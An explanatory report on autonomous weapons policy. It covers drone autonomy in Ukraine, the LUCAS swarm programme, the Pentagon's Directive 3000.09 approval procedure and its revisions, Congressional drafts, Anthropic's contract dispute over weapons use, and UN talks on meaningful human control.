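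The commercial case holds even if Tseng's figure is wrong. He told Newdick that one type of drone, with a range of about 62 miles, costs $8,000, of which the AI pilot accounts for about $1,000. If the $7,000 version without it hits one time in ten, each hit costs $70,000. The extra $1,000 pays for itself if the hit rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, and at 50% the cost per hit falls to $16,000. An army short of both money and pilots would buy the AI pilot on much weaker evidence than a safety regulator would accept. A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the operator picked the right target.

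Russia seems to have gone further. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, though Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements may be true if the V2U can choose a target without an operator but can't plan a whole mission. CSIS gives no figures for how often the V2U strikes the wrong target, and it is arguing that the United States should hurry.

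Some drones navigate by themselves but play no part in choosing targets. According to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026), Russia has fitted Gerans, its version of the Shahed, with stored images of the ground so that they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. The drone works out where it is by comparing its camera's view with these images. If planners gave it a power station's coordinates before launch, they chose the target, and better navigation only makes the drone more likely to reach it.

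Ukraine has also found a way to resist jamming without giving up the pilot's control. Some of its drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. But the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, which is not possible with target lock alone once the radio fails. One part of Ukraine's forces has thus responded to the heaviest jamming of any war largely by replacing the radio link with a cable. That is good evidence against the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, at least at short range, though a cable cannot reach targets 800 kilometres away.

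### Replicator and LUCAS

The Pentagon wants to use cheap drones over such distances, and in numbers that would be hard to fly one by one. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous craft within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted people would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster computers and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, said at the time that there was "no AI running around on its own" in the department.

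The larger Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. CSIS reports that the group started with $225 million and that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The mission statement that Vincent quotes includes "winning the cost exchange" but does not mention operators.

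The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a one-way attack drone based on the Shahed that costs about $35,000. Newdick puts its range at around half that of the Shahed, which can fly 1,000 miles or more. American forces first used LUCAS in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026, without AI pilots. In May the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software to let groups of the drones coordinate, change route and carry on when communications are poor. The work was due to end with a demonstration in autumn 2026 in which one operator would direct a swarm. The results do not appear to be public.

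According to Newdick, the operator keeps authority over strike decisions and can override or redirect the swarm at any time, while the software handles navigation, coordination and the general running of the mission. He also writes that the US military currently requires a person in or on the loop for potentially deadly actions. The directive does not require this, so a promise about LUCAS would have to come from a decision about this programme or from the orders for a particular operation.

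Tseng says his company's policy is for a person always to make "the moral decision behind the use of lethal force". He compares this with launching a cruise missile, where the AI helps carry out a decision a person has already made. The comparison suggests that the person could decide at launch, hours before impact. Someone who launches a cruise missile at a known building has chosen the target, but someone who sends a swarm to destroy the air defences in a district might leave software to choose which launchers and radars to attack.

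Only some of the LUCAS drones in a swarm carry satellite terminals. They can relay messages to the others, which communicate with one another by short-range radio. This saves money, but if the enemy shoots down or jams the drones with terminals, the operator loses contact with the whole group at once. Extra terminals help if the enemy shoots down one or two of these drones, but much less if a jammer blocks all the terminals.

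Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control*, a trade-press analysis, argues that the demonstration should be judged on measures such as how well the swarm tolerates lost communications, how it assigns targets and how safely it behaves. It also describes a possible attack in which decoys lead the defenders to reveal their positions and other drones then strike launchers or command vehicles. If an operator had already selected that air defence battery, the software could divide its launchers among the drones as targets and the attack would still be semi-autonomous. Attacking a radar that switched on in the next valley would need a new approval or an autonomous mode. Public statements about LUCAS don't specify whether the swarm would attack only preselected targets or also new ones if it lost its satellite link, or whether a drone could take over the target of one that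 had been shot down.

Cheap drones make it easier to abort when in doubt, because a force can launch more of them. Suppose LUCAS had the same accuracy as the search munition in the example and half its links failed. Drones that aborted when the link failed would cost about $84,000 per hit, compared with $49,000 for drones with no operator. They would also strike about three false targets per hundred hits, compared with 33. Each false strike avoided would therefore cost roughly $120,000, much less than most American missiles. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the time lost if a launcher escapes while the next drone is on its way. But the Pentagon could replace them with real figures from the demonstration if it recorded what the swarm did each time the link failed.

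## The Pentagon's approval procedure and efforts to make it law

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve a LUCAS swarm before development, and again before troops receive it, if it has a mode for choosing its own targets. A swarm that attacks only targets its operator has picked can go through the ordinary purchasing system. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal order that a Deputy Secretary of Defense can replace by signing a new version. Kathleen Hicks did so in January 2023, replacing the version Ashton Carter had signed in 2012. In 2026 the president ordered another rewrite, a Senate committee voted to put much of the procedure into law, and an AI company refused to sell its software for weapons that the directive would allow.

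### How a weapon gets approved

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a new weapon goes through five steps:

1. **Classification:** The programme office, the team buying the weapon, works out whether it needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. So are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment. The exempt defences may select equipment as targets, but not people.
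2. **Approval for development:** The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. It must leave room for appropriate human judgment, keep each attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and account for risks to anything that is not a target. The office also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
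3. **Testing:** Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody expected.
4. **Approval for fielding:** The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place. The three now want results: trained operators, controls that those operators understand, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
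5. **Later changes:** A new version needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

An exempt weapon does not need the three signatures, but it still needs testing, operator training and a legal review. The programme office must record why it thinks the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the department will advise on doubtful cases, but only on request.

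The procedure starts at formal development, which means Milestone B, when a major programme moves into full engineering, or a comparable point in a smaller programme. Before then, a laboratory can build and fly an autonomous prototype without senior approval. Sending the prototype to a war would count as fielding and need approval, but taking it to an exercise would not.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver. A waiver does not cover the duty to design for human judgment or the services' duty to obtain a legal review, because those duties are in other paragraphs.

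The directive sets no numerical threshold. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of an unintended attack must fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target. The search munition in the earlier example, which hit a false target on 23% of flights, might therefore pass or fail depending on who held the three posts and where they expected commanders to use it.

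### Three weapons in the procedure

| Weapon | Class | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot-type defence on automatic | Operator-supervised | No | It defends a crewed base against fast attacks and fires at equipment |
| Search munition with no data link | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding | No exemption covers a weapon that goes looking for targets to attack |
| Mine | None | No | The directive excludes mines by name |

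Whether Patriot is exempt from senior review depends on whether its crew can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The shootdowns of 2003 give reason to doubt that, and Hawley, the Army psychologist, considered a badly trained crew no supervision at all. But the definition is based on what the designers built the system to allow, and the programme office applies it to its own product. The exemption also does not take into account how many friendly aircraft are overhead, which was the most important factor in Iraq. Senior review might not have saved the three airmen, since it takes place years before a particular war, but the exempted class includes the weapons with the worst public record of mistakes.

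The directive affects search munitions most. LOCAAS as first designed, with no operator, would have needed both approvals, although its test flights would have needed none because it was still a laboratory project. It would easily have met the limits on time and area, since it carried half an hour of fuel and had a planned search area. The difficulty for officials would have been the risk to non-targets. Jacques showed that the rate of false attacks depends as much on the place as on the weapon, so it would be sensible to approve such a munition for open desert or sea but not for a valley full of lorries. The directive allows this, since it requires a new review for a substantially different environment and forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approval.

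The directive exempts mines from these requirements, and neither edition gives a reason. The most likely reason is that treaties and the separate landmine policy already covered mines, and that officials did not want to reopen the argument over Korea. That reasoning suits a pressure plate better than a munition with its own sensors and software, such as the Intelligent Munitions System that the Army planned in 2005. The landmine policy covers how long such a weapon stays live and which commander approves its use, but not whether its software can tell a tank from a bus. The directive's glossary doesn't define a mine, so the Army could avoid senior review by classifying such a munition as one.

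### Changes between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 edition is longer, at 24 pages against 15, and Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found it helpful, with a flowchart and a working group to guide programme offices and no major new limits. The department's own account, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes the core as unchanged. A comparison with the text that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 mostly supports this, but some of the smaller changes matter:

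| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as expected | They "will provide sufficient confidence" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Exempt defences | Crewed bases and crewed craft | Also drones, robotic vessels and networked launchers away from the base |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft may not pick new targets | No separate rule |
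| Military signatory | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman |
| Who may request a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Four officials, joined by "or" |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly protected | Required elsewhere, with no express protection |
| AI | No specific tests | Ethical principles, resistance to deception, quick reprogramming |

The 2023 edition requires better evidence for weapons that the three officials review, but it exempts more weapons from their review. The widest new exemption is for weapons that defend drones. Under the 2012 edition, a supervised weapon that fired automatically against a sudden or massed attack was exempt only if it protected a crew or garrison. The 2023 edition also exempts one that protects an uncrewed boat, even if the attack is neither sudden nor massed. The targets must still be equipment, so the danger is mostly to people inside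 it, as it was for the crew of the Tornado.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Both editions set the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither requires a person in the loop, or even on the loop. A commander who understands a search munition, chooses an area of desert and launches it has exercised judgment. If the three officials consider that sufficient, the weapon meets the standard even though nobody can recall it after launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has never been clearly defined.

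The Pentagon left the directive vague on purpose, arguing that one fixed rule would be wrong for most weapons. A rule strict enough for a strike on a town would stop Phalanx from firing by itself at a missile five seconds away, but relaxing it to suit Phalanx would allow almost anything. Rules that name a device also go out of date. If the 2012 directive had required a live video link, engineers would have spent ten years fitting links that an enemy could jam. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and sets requirements instead, Breaking Defense reported.

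Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons operating without meaningful human control. Its 2023 review treats the directive as no substitute, because such a policy forbids nothing outright and binds only one department of one government. The group has also worried since the directive's first edition that the Pentagon can waive its own review.

The Pentagon writes the directive's standard, applies it and publishes no decisions, so the word "appropriate" cannot acquire a meaning that outsiders could hold anyone to. "Reasonable care" is no more precise, but drivers know roughly what it requires because courts have decided thousands of cases and published the results. The objection to the directive's flexibility would be much weaker if the Pentagon released even short summaries of which weapons it had approved, for which places, and on what evidence.

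In 2026 the debate turned to the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating them rather than replacing them, and notes that the directive's terms are now used in mainstream debates. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would change less than it seems to. Software such as Maven would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator approved each target, so it would still be exempt from senior review. It would, however, become subject to the rules on testing and readable controls, which could be useful.

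A narrower definition of "autonomous" would exempt some weapons from senior approval even if the procedure itself stayed the same. Britain's Ministry of Defence once applied the term only to systems able to understand a commander's intent. Under that definition, a search munition like LOCAAS would not need senior approval. The glossary is therefore the first place to look for changes in the next edition.

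### ATLAS and the rewording of a notice

In February 2019 the US Army invited companies to a meeting about ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The project would use cameras and AI to help the crews of armoured vehicles, and the notice said that vehicles would "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Quartz, a news site, reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into killing machines. Within days the Army had added text saying that the project remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that nothing in the notice changed the policy on autonomy, and that officials would check every use of AI against the department's legal and ethical standards.

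The added sentences do not describe any part of the weapon. Army engineers then told reporters that the software would point out possible threats, but a soldier would still judge whether each one was hostile and press the switch that fires the gun. By their account, ATLAS had always been semi-autonomous, and the mistake was the word "engage", which means "attack" in the directive and so overstated the weapon's autonomy. Engineers had been just as loose in using "man-in-the-loop" for the Hornet mine, which overstated human control.

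The directive may affect designs as well as descriptions. A gun that fired by itself at people would have needed signatures from three senior officials, and the switch may have been included in the design to avoid that delay. A public notice would not show this kind of deterrence. But the better documented cases of a changed design all have other causes. The Air Force gave LOCAAS an operator years before the directive existed, and the Army removed the override switch from Spider because Congress moved the money.

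Two laws give Congress more information than the public has. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and the one for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If those reports recorded how often programmes changed their designs to pass review or to avoid it, Congress could answer the question that the ATLAS notice leaves open.

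### How firmly each kind of rule binds

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can make exceptions | What happens if the Pentagon breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Deputy Secretary | Discipline inside the department |
| Presidential memorandum | President | President | Whatever the president chooses |
| Act of Congress | Congress, usually with the president | Whoever the act names | Hearings, lost funding, occasionally a lawsuit |
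| Supplier's contract | Both parties | Supplier | A lawsuit, or the supplier stops selling |

A Pentagon directive is easier than a law to write well, and easier to undo. The officials who draft it know the weapons and can correct a poorly worded clause without going through Congress, but they also work for a Secretary of Defense who wants those weapons.

### The presidential order and the Autonomous Warfare Command

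President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires a review every year. According to the White House text, the update should lead the military to adopt AI with care and to choose systems that "respect the chain of command". That requirement does not ensure human judgment about targets, since a swarm that attacked only on a general's orders but chose every target itself would fully meet it.

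The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is more reassuring, promising systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the ordered change as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*). The directive predates both administrations, and its central phrase has remained in place under three presidents.

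Ninety days is a short time to rewrite test standards. Senator Gallego asked Hegseth how the new edition would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting software as well as by weapons, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff working on civilian harm. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this relatively obscure document became the centre of an argument in Washington. The September deadline passed, and the 2023 edition remains the public text. A yearly review could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but it also gives people who find the rules inconvenient a regular chance to loosen them.

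The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put a more practical strain on the procedure. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt weapons together near the front. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that an army wins by adapting and that no single type of drone is decisive. If the command updated a drone's software every two weeks, it would produce 26 versions a year, and any of them might change what the drone accepts as a target.

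The three Pentagon officials responsible for approval would not have time to review 26 versions of every drone. They would have to approve a range of changes in advance and let the command decide when an update fell outside it. That could work if independent testers ran each version against the same set of false targets before its release. Without such a test, a programme manager under pressure would decide what counted as "substantially" different software under the rule.

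The directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to submit weapons for review. It requires other commanders to use weapons as approved. Special Operations Command is on the first list because it buys some of its own equipment, and Hegseth wants the new command to have similar "service-like authorities". The new command would both develop and use autonomous weapons, but unless the next edition adds it to that list, it would have no clear duty to submit its designs for approval, even though the directive would otherwise apply to it.

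A new combatant command requires legislation. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. According to their memo, as reported by Vincent, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation is not forthcoming. The command might then start work with delegated powers before Congress has decided what limits to attach to them.

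### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum. Its rules on autonomy largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The Arms Control Association lists what the draft would require of a weapon:

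- human operators can supervise it, and receive enough data to do so
- they can intervene in an attack or end it
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control
- it records the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- it complies with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create an archive of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such an archive might have helped with the Patriot missile system, whose near misses in 1991 are known only from anecdotes.

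The committee's list would do more than write the directive into law. A munition that searches for targets without a communications link could be approved today if officials judged the risk acceptable. It would fail almost every requirement on the list, as summarised, because nobody can supervise it, stop it or take it over once it has left the aircraft. A drone that keeps searching after a jammer cuts its link would have the same problem. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that choosing the search area and time limit is a form of supervision, so the effect would depend on the exact definitions. The committee is very unlikely to have meant to ban all such weapons, since it largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

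The draft's enforcement looks weaker than its list of requirements. Courts seldom hear disputes about how the military designs a weapon, so Congress would have to rely on hearings and the budget, as it did with Spider. The draft assigns testing to DOT&E, the office whose reports exposed Spider's faults, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. After such a cut, the office could check that the paperwork existed but probably couldn't test a swarm in flight against determined jamming.

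Several other members of Congress had their own versions. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, who wants people to retain authority over lethal force. The committee's text included substantial parts of a bill he had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills. Some Democratic proposals were more specific than the committee's text about limits on domestic surveillance.

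The draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, had sought such a ban in 2023. Congress had adopted a weaker measure in the fiscal 2025 act, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

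The ban changes little for the Pentagon, since no American commander is asking for a computer that can start a nuclear war. It also doesn't address the likelier danger. If warning software misidentified signals as incoming missiles, a president with only minutes to decide might personally order a launch, much as a Patriot crew fired at the Tornado because of a label on a screen. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have gone further and banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left that provision out. Her rule would be harder to write, because planners already use many kinds of software to work out routes and effects, and legislators would have to define which of these count as AI.

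Congress had legislated on military AI before, mostly to speed up its adoption. LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence act, many of which aim to speed adoption. Others require standards and a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged negotiators to put strong limits into the final bill for fiscal 2027.

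The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, combining the bill the committee reported in June with the one the House passed on 22 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned ships. When it was released, the negotiated text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature, and until then the directive remained the main American rule on the subject.

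### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also set limits by refusing to sell its product for certain uses. Anthropic's Pentagon contract for Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected the change. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's treatment of the company in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

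Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more about who should decide how the armed forces use AI than about the weapons themselves. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

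The Pentagon's point has considerable merit. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a commander doesn't want to discover a contractual limit in the middle of a battle. Anthropic would reply that a manufacturer knows best where its product fails, and that makers of engines and explosives also state what their goods are unfit for. That is a reason for the Pentagon to heed such a warning, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for giving one when the department could have bought from someone else.

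The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while the case continued. It gave more weight to the government's control over its wartime purchases than to the financial harm to one firm. Neither ruling was about whether a weapon needs a person in control, and neither could have made the Pentagon keep the contract's limits.

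The directive also has no "fully autonomous" category. Anthropic used the phrase for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. That would exclude Patriot in automatic mode, because a crew can still stop a launch. People could dispute whether it covers a swarm whose single operator has a veto but no time to use it. A contract that uses the phrase needs to define it, preferably with examples.

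OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's was collapsing. The clause it published bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires appropriate human judgment but not a person in the loop, so the clause may rule out very little. OpenAI says the agreement fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so a later rewrite would not loosen them. If so, the contract could hold the Pentagon to the 2023 directive after the directive is no longer in force.

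The phrase "any lawful use" makes the difference between a directive and an act of Congress more important. A use that breaks Pentagon policy can still be lawful, so a supplier who accepts the phrase has no grounds to object if the department waives its own review. If Congress passed the committee's list, any lawful use would have to meet the requirements for supervision and termination, and suppliers would not need to negotiate them. Trump's memorandum increases the pressure on suppliers to accept the phrase. According to Crowell & Moring, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts under the memorandum with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies.

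## Human control in other governments' policies and UN talks

The American directive lets senior Pentagon officials decide how much human judgment a new weapon needs. Britain, France and China have described human control in their own terms, and since 2014 governments have sought common wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the mines protocol. Nearly all say people must stay in control, but they disagree about which weapons that rules out.

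### What each formula would permit

Three weapons already described illustrate the differences: a self-destructing anti-vehicle mine such as the BLU-91/B, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone, and the Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode.

**Britain.** In 2011 the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no country had any, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had none and wanted none. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". This covers far more weapons but demands less of each. Involvement can mean supervising a weapon live or setting its limits beforehand, so a crew that chose the Harpy drone's search area, flight time and type of target radar could comply without any further contact with it. A British delegate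 took the same line at the Geneva talks in September 2026, saying that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls that the law may require, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

**France.** The French government has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but not partially autonomous ones, which it may develop and use under a human commander. The armed forces' ethics committee made this distinction in a 2021 opinion. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the framework set for it and act without any human commander assessing the situation. Harpy is only partially autonomous under this definition because it follows fixed rules inside an area that people chose. Probably no weapon in service meets the definition of full autonomy, since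 few commanders want a weapon that can change its own orders.

**China.** In papers of 2018 and 2022, China gave five characteristics of the weapons it would ban. They are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five, so the ban would not cover one that can be switched off. The 2022 paper also describes *acceptable* autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time. The mine and Harpy fit neither description, because they do not learn and nobody can suspend them.

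**Russia** accepts that human control helps a weapon comply with the law of war, but opposes any new rule about it. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

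The most detailed proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is not a government. Since 2021 it has wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation of use, and would require supervision by someone who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplies treaty wording for two of these points. One clause would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost exactly how the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out targets that are military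 objectives only through their use, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, because the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

The table also includes the UN draft of December 2025, discussed below.

| Formula | Self-destructing anti-vehicle mine | Harpy | Phalanx on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | No answer on whether a mine "identifies" targets; if it does, setting the timer may be enough | Permitted if the limits set in advance suit the place | Permitted |
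| France, 2021 | Permitted | Permitted under a human commander | Permitted |
| China, 2022 | No answer: neither banned nor acceptable | No answer: neither banned nor acceptable | Permitted while the crew can stop it |
| Russia, 2026 | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides |
| Red Cross, 2021 and 2026 | No answer on whether the rules cover mines; if they do, it fails if a bus can set it off | Suitable target, but fails on supervision | Permitted if the crew can intervene in time |
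| UN draft, December 2025 | No answer on whether a mine "identifies" targets; the timer would help it comply | Permitted within limits on time, area and targets | Permitted |

No government's formula clearly prohibits any of the three weapons, partly because governments write definitions with their own arsenals in mind and partly because they are most willing to give up weapons that nobody has built. Only the Red Cross proposals would force changes to equipment. A mine would need a sensor that can tell a tank from a bus, and Harpy would need a data link like Harop's. Even under those proposals, Phalanx is a close call, since an incoming missile may leave the crew only about five seconds to act.

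### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires governments to review new weapons for legality. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy. Ministers had been assuring Parliament that British weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control consisted of. Under the 2011 definition, an official could call a weapon controlled simply because it was not sophisticated enough to be autonomous. Article 36 called instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. It later explained that the people responsible must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a positive step to start each attack, and somebody must be accountable for the result.

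The word "individual" made meaningful human control over "individual attacks" a demanding standard. Whether a commander who launches Harpy over a district has started one attack or several depends on how many radars are there and how far apart they are. Most governments that adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" left out "individual attacks".

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly after the Geneva talks began in 2014, largely because it had no agreed definition, so governments that disagreed about the Phalanx naval gun system could all endorse it. The United States preferred its own standard of "appropriate human judgment", arguing that "control" suggested a person operating the weapon by hand. In 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's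 *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 that group agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, *human-machine interaction* may take various forms, at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. None of the principles requires meaningful human control, which is a much stronger term than "interaction", since interaction includes an engineer writing a target list two years before a war.

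Supporters of firmer rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2025 one, after its change of government. The resolutions mainly called for reports, consultations and progress in the Geneva talks, which a government can favour without wanting to give up any weapon. The vote totals are therefore weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they look.

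### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the members of the convention told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft the contents of a treaty without a prior agreement to have one. Their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states accepted his text as a basis for negotiations by early September 2026, up from 42 a year earlier.

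The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Delegates had disputed the word "identify" that September (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The word could affect whether the text covers mines with pressure fuzes, because such a fuze engages whatever presses it but arguably does not identify it.

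The draft's standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said that states *should* ensure this through measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal effects of the weapon's choices
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself, including through learning
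- a way to switch the weapon off in time "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects

The "and/or" wording would have let a timer replace an operator, as the mines protocol does. Harpy could have complied by destroying itself when its fuel ran low, which limits how long the danger lasts but not whom the explosion harms.

At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, much of the argument was about word order. The chairman proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer described the control. Israel welcomed the change because people could take the old wording to mean continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended putting "human" before both nouns. Greece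 preferred the old order but could accept the new one, since another sentence made clear that people exercised the control.

Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicted the notion of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC took a middle position, which seems the most useful. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. They can control the effects beforehand if they know enough about the place and the targets. This position would allow Phalanx at sea and weigh against using a search munition over a town, although neither has a person approving each shot.

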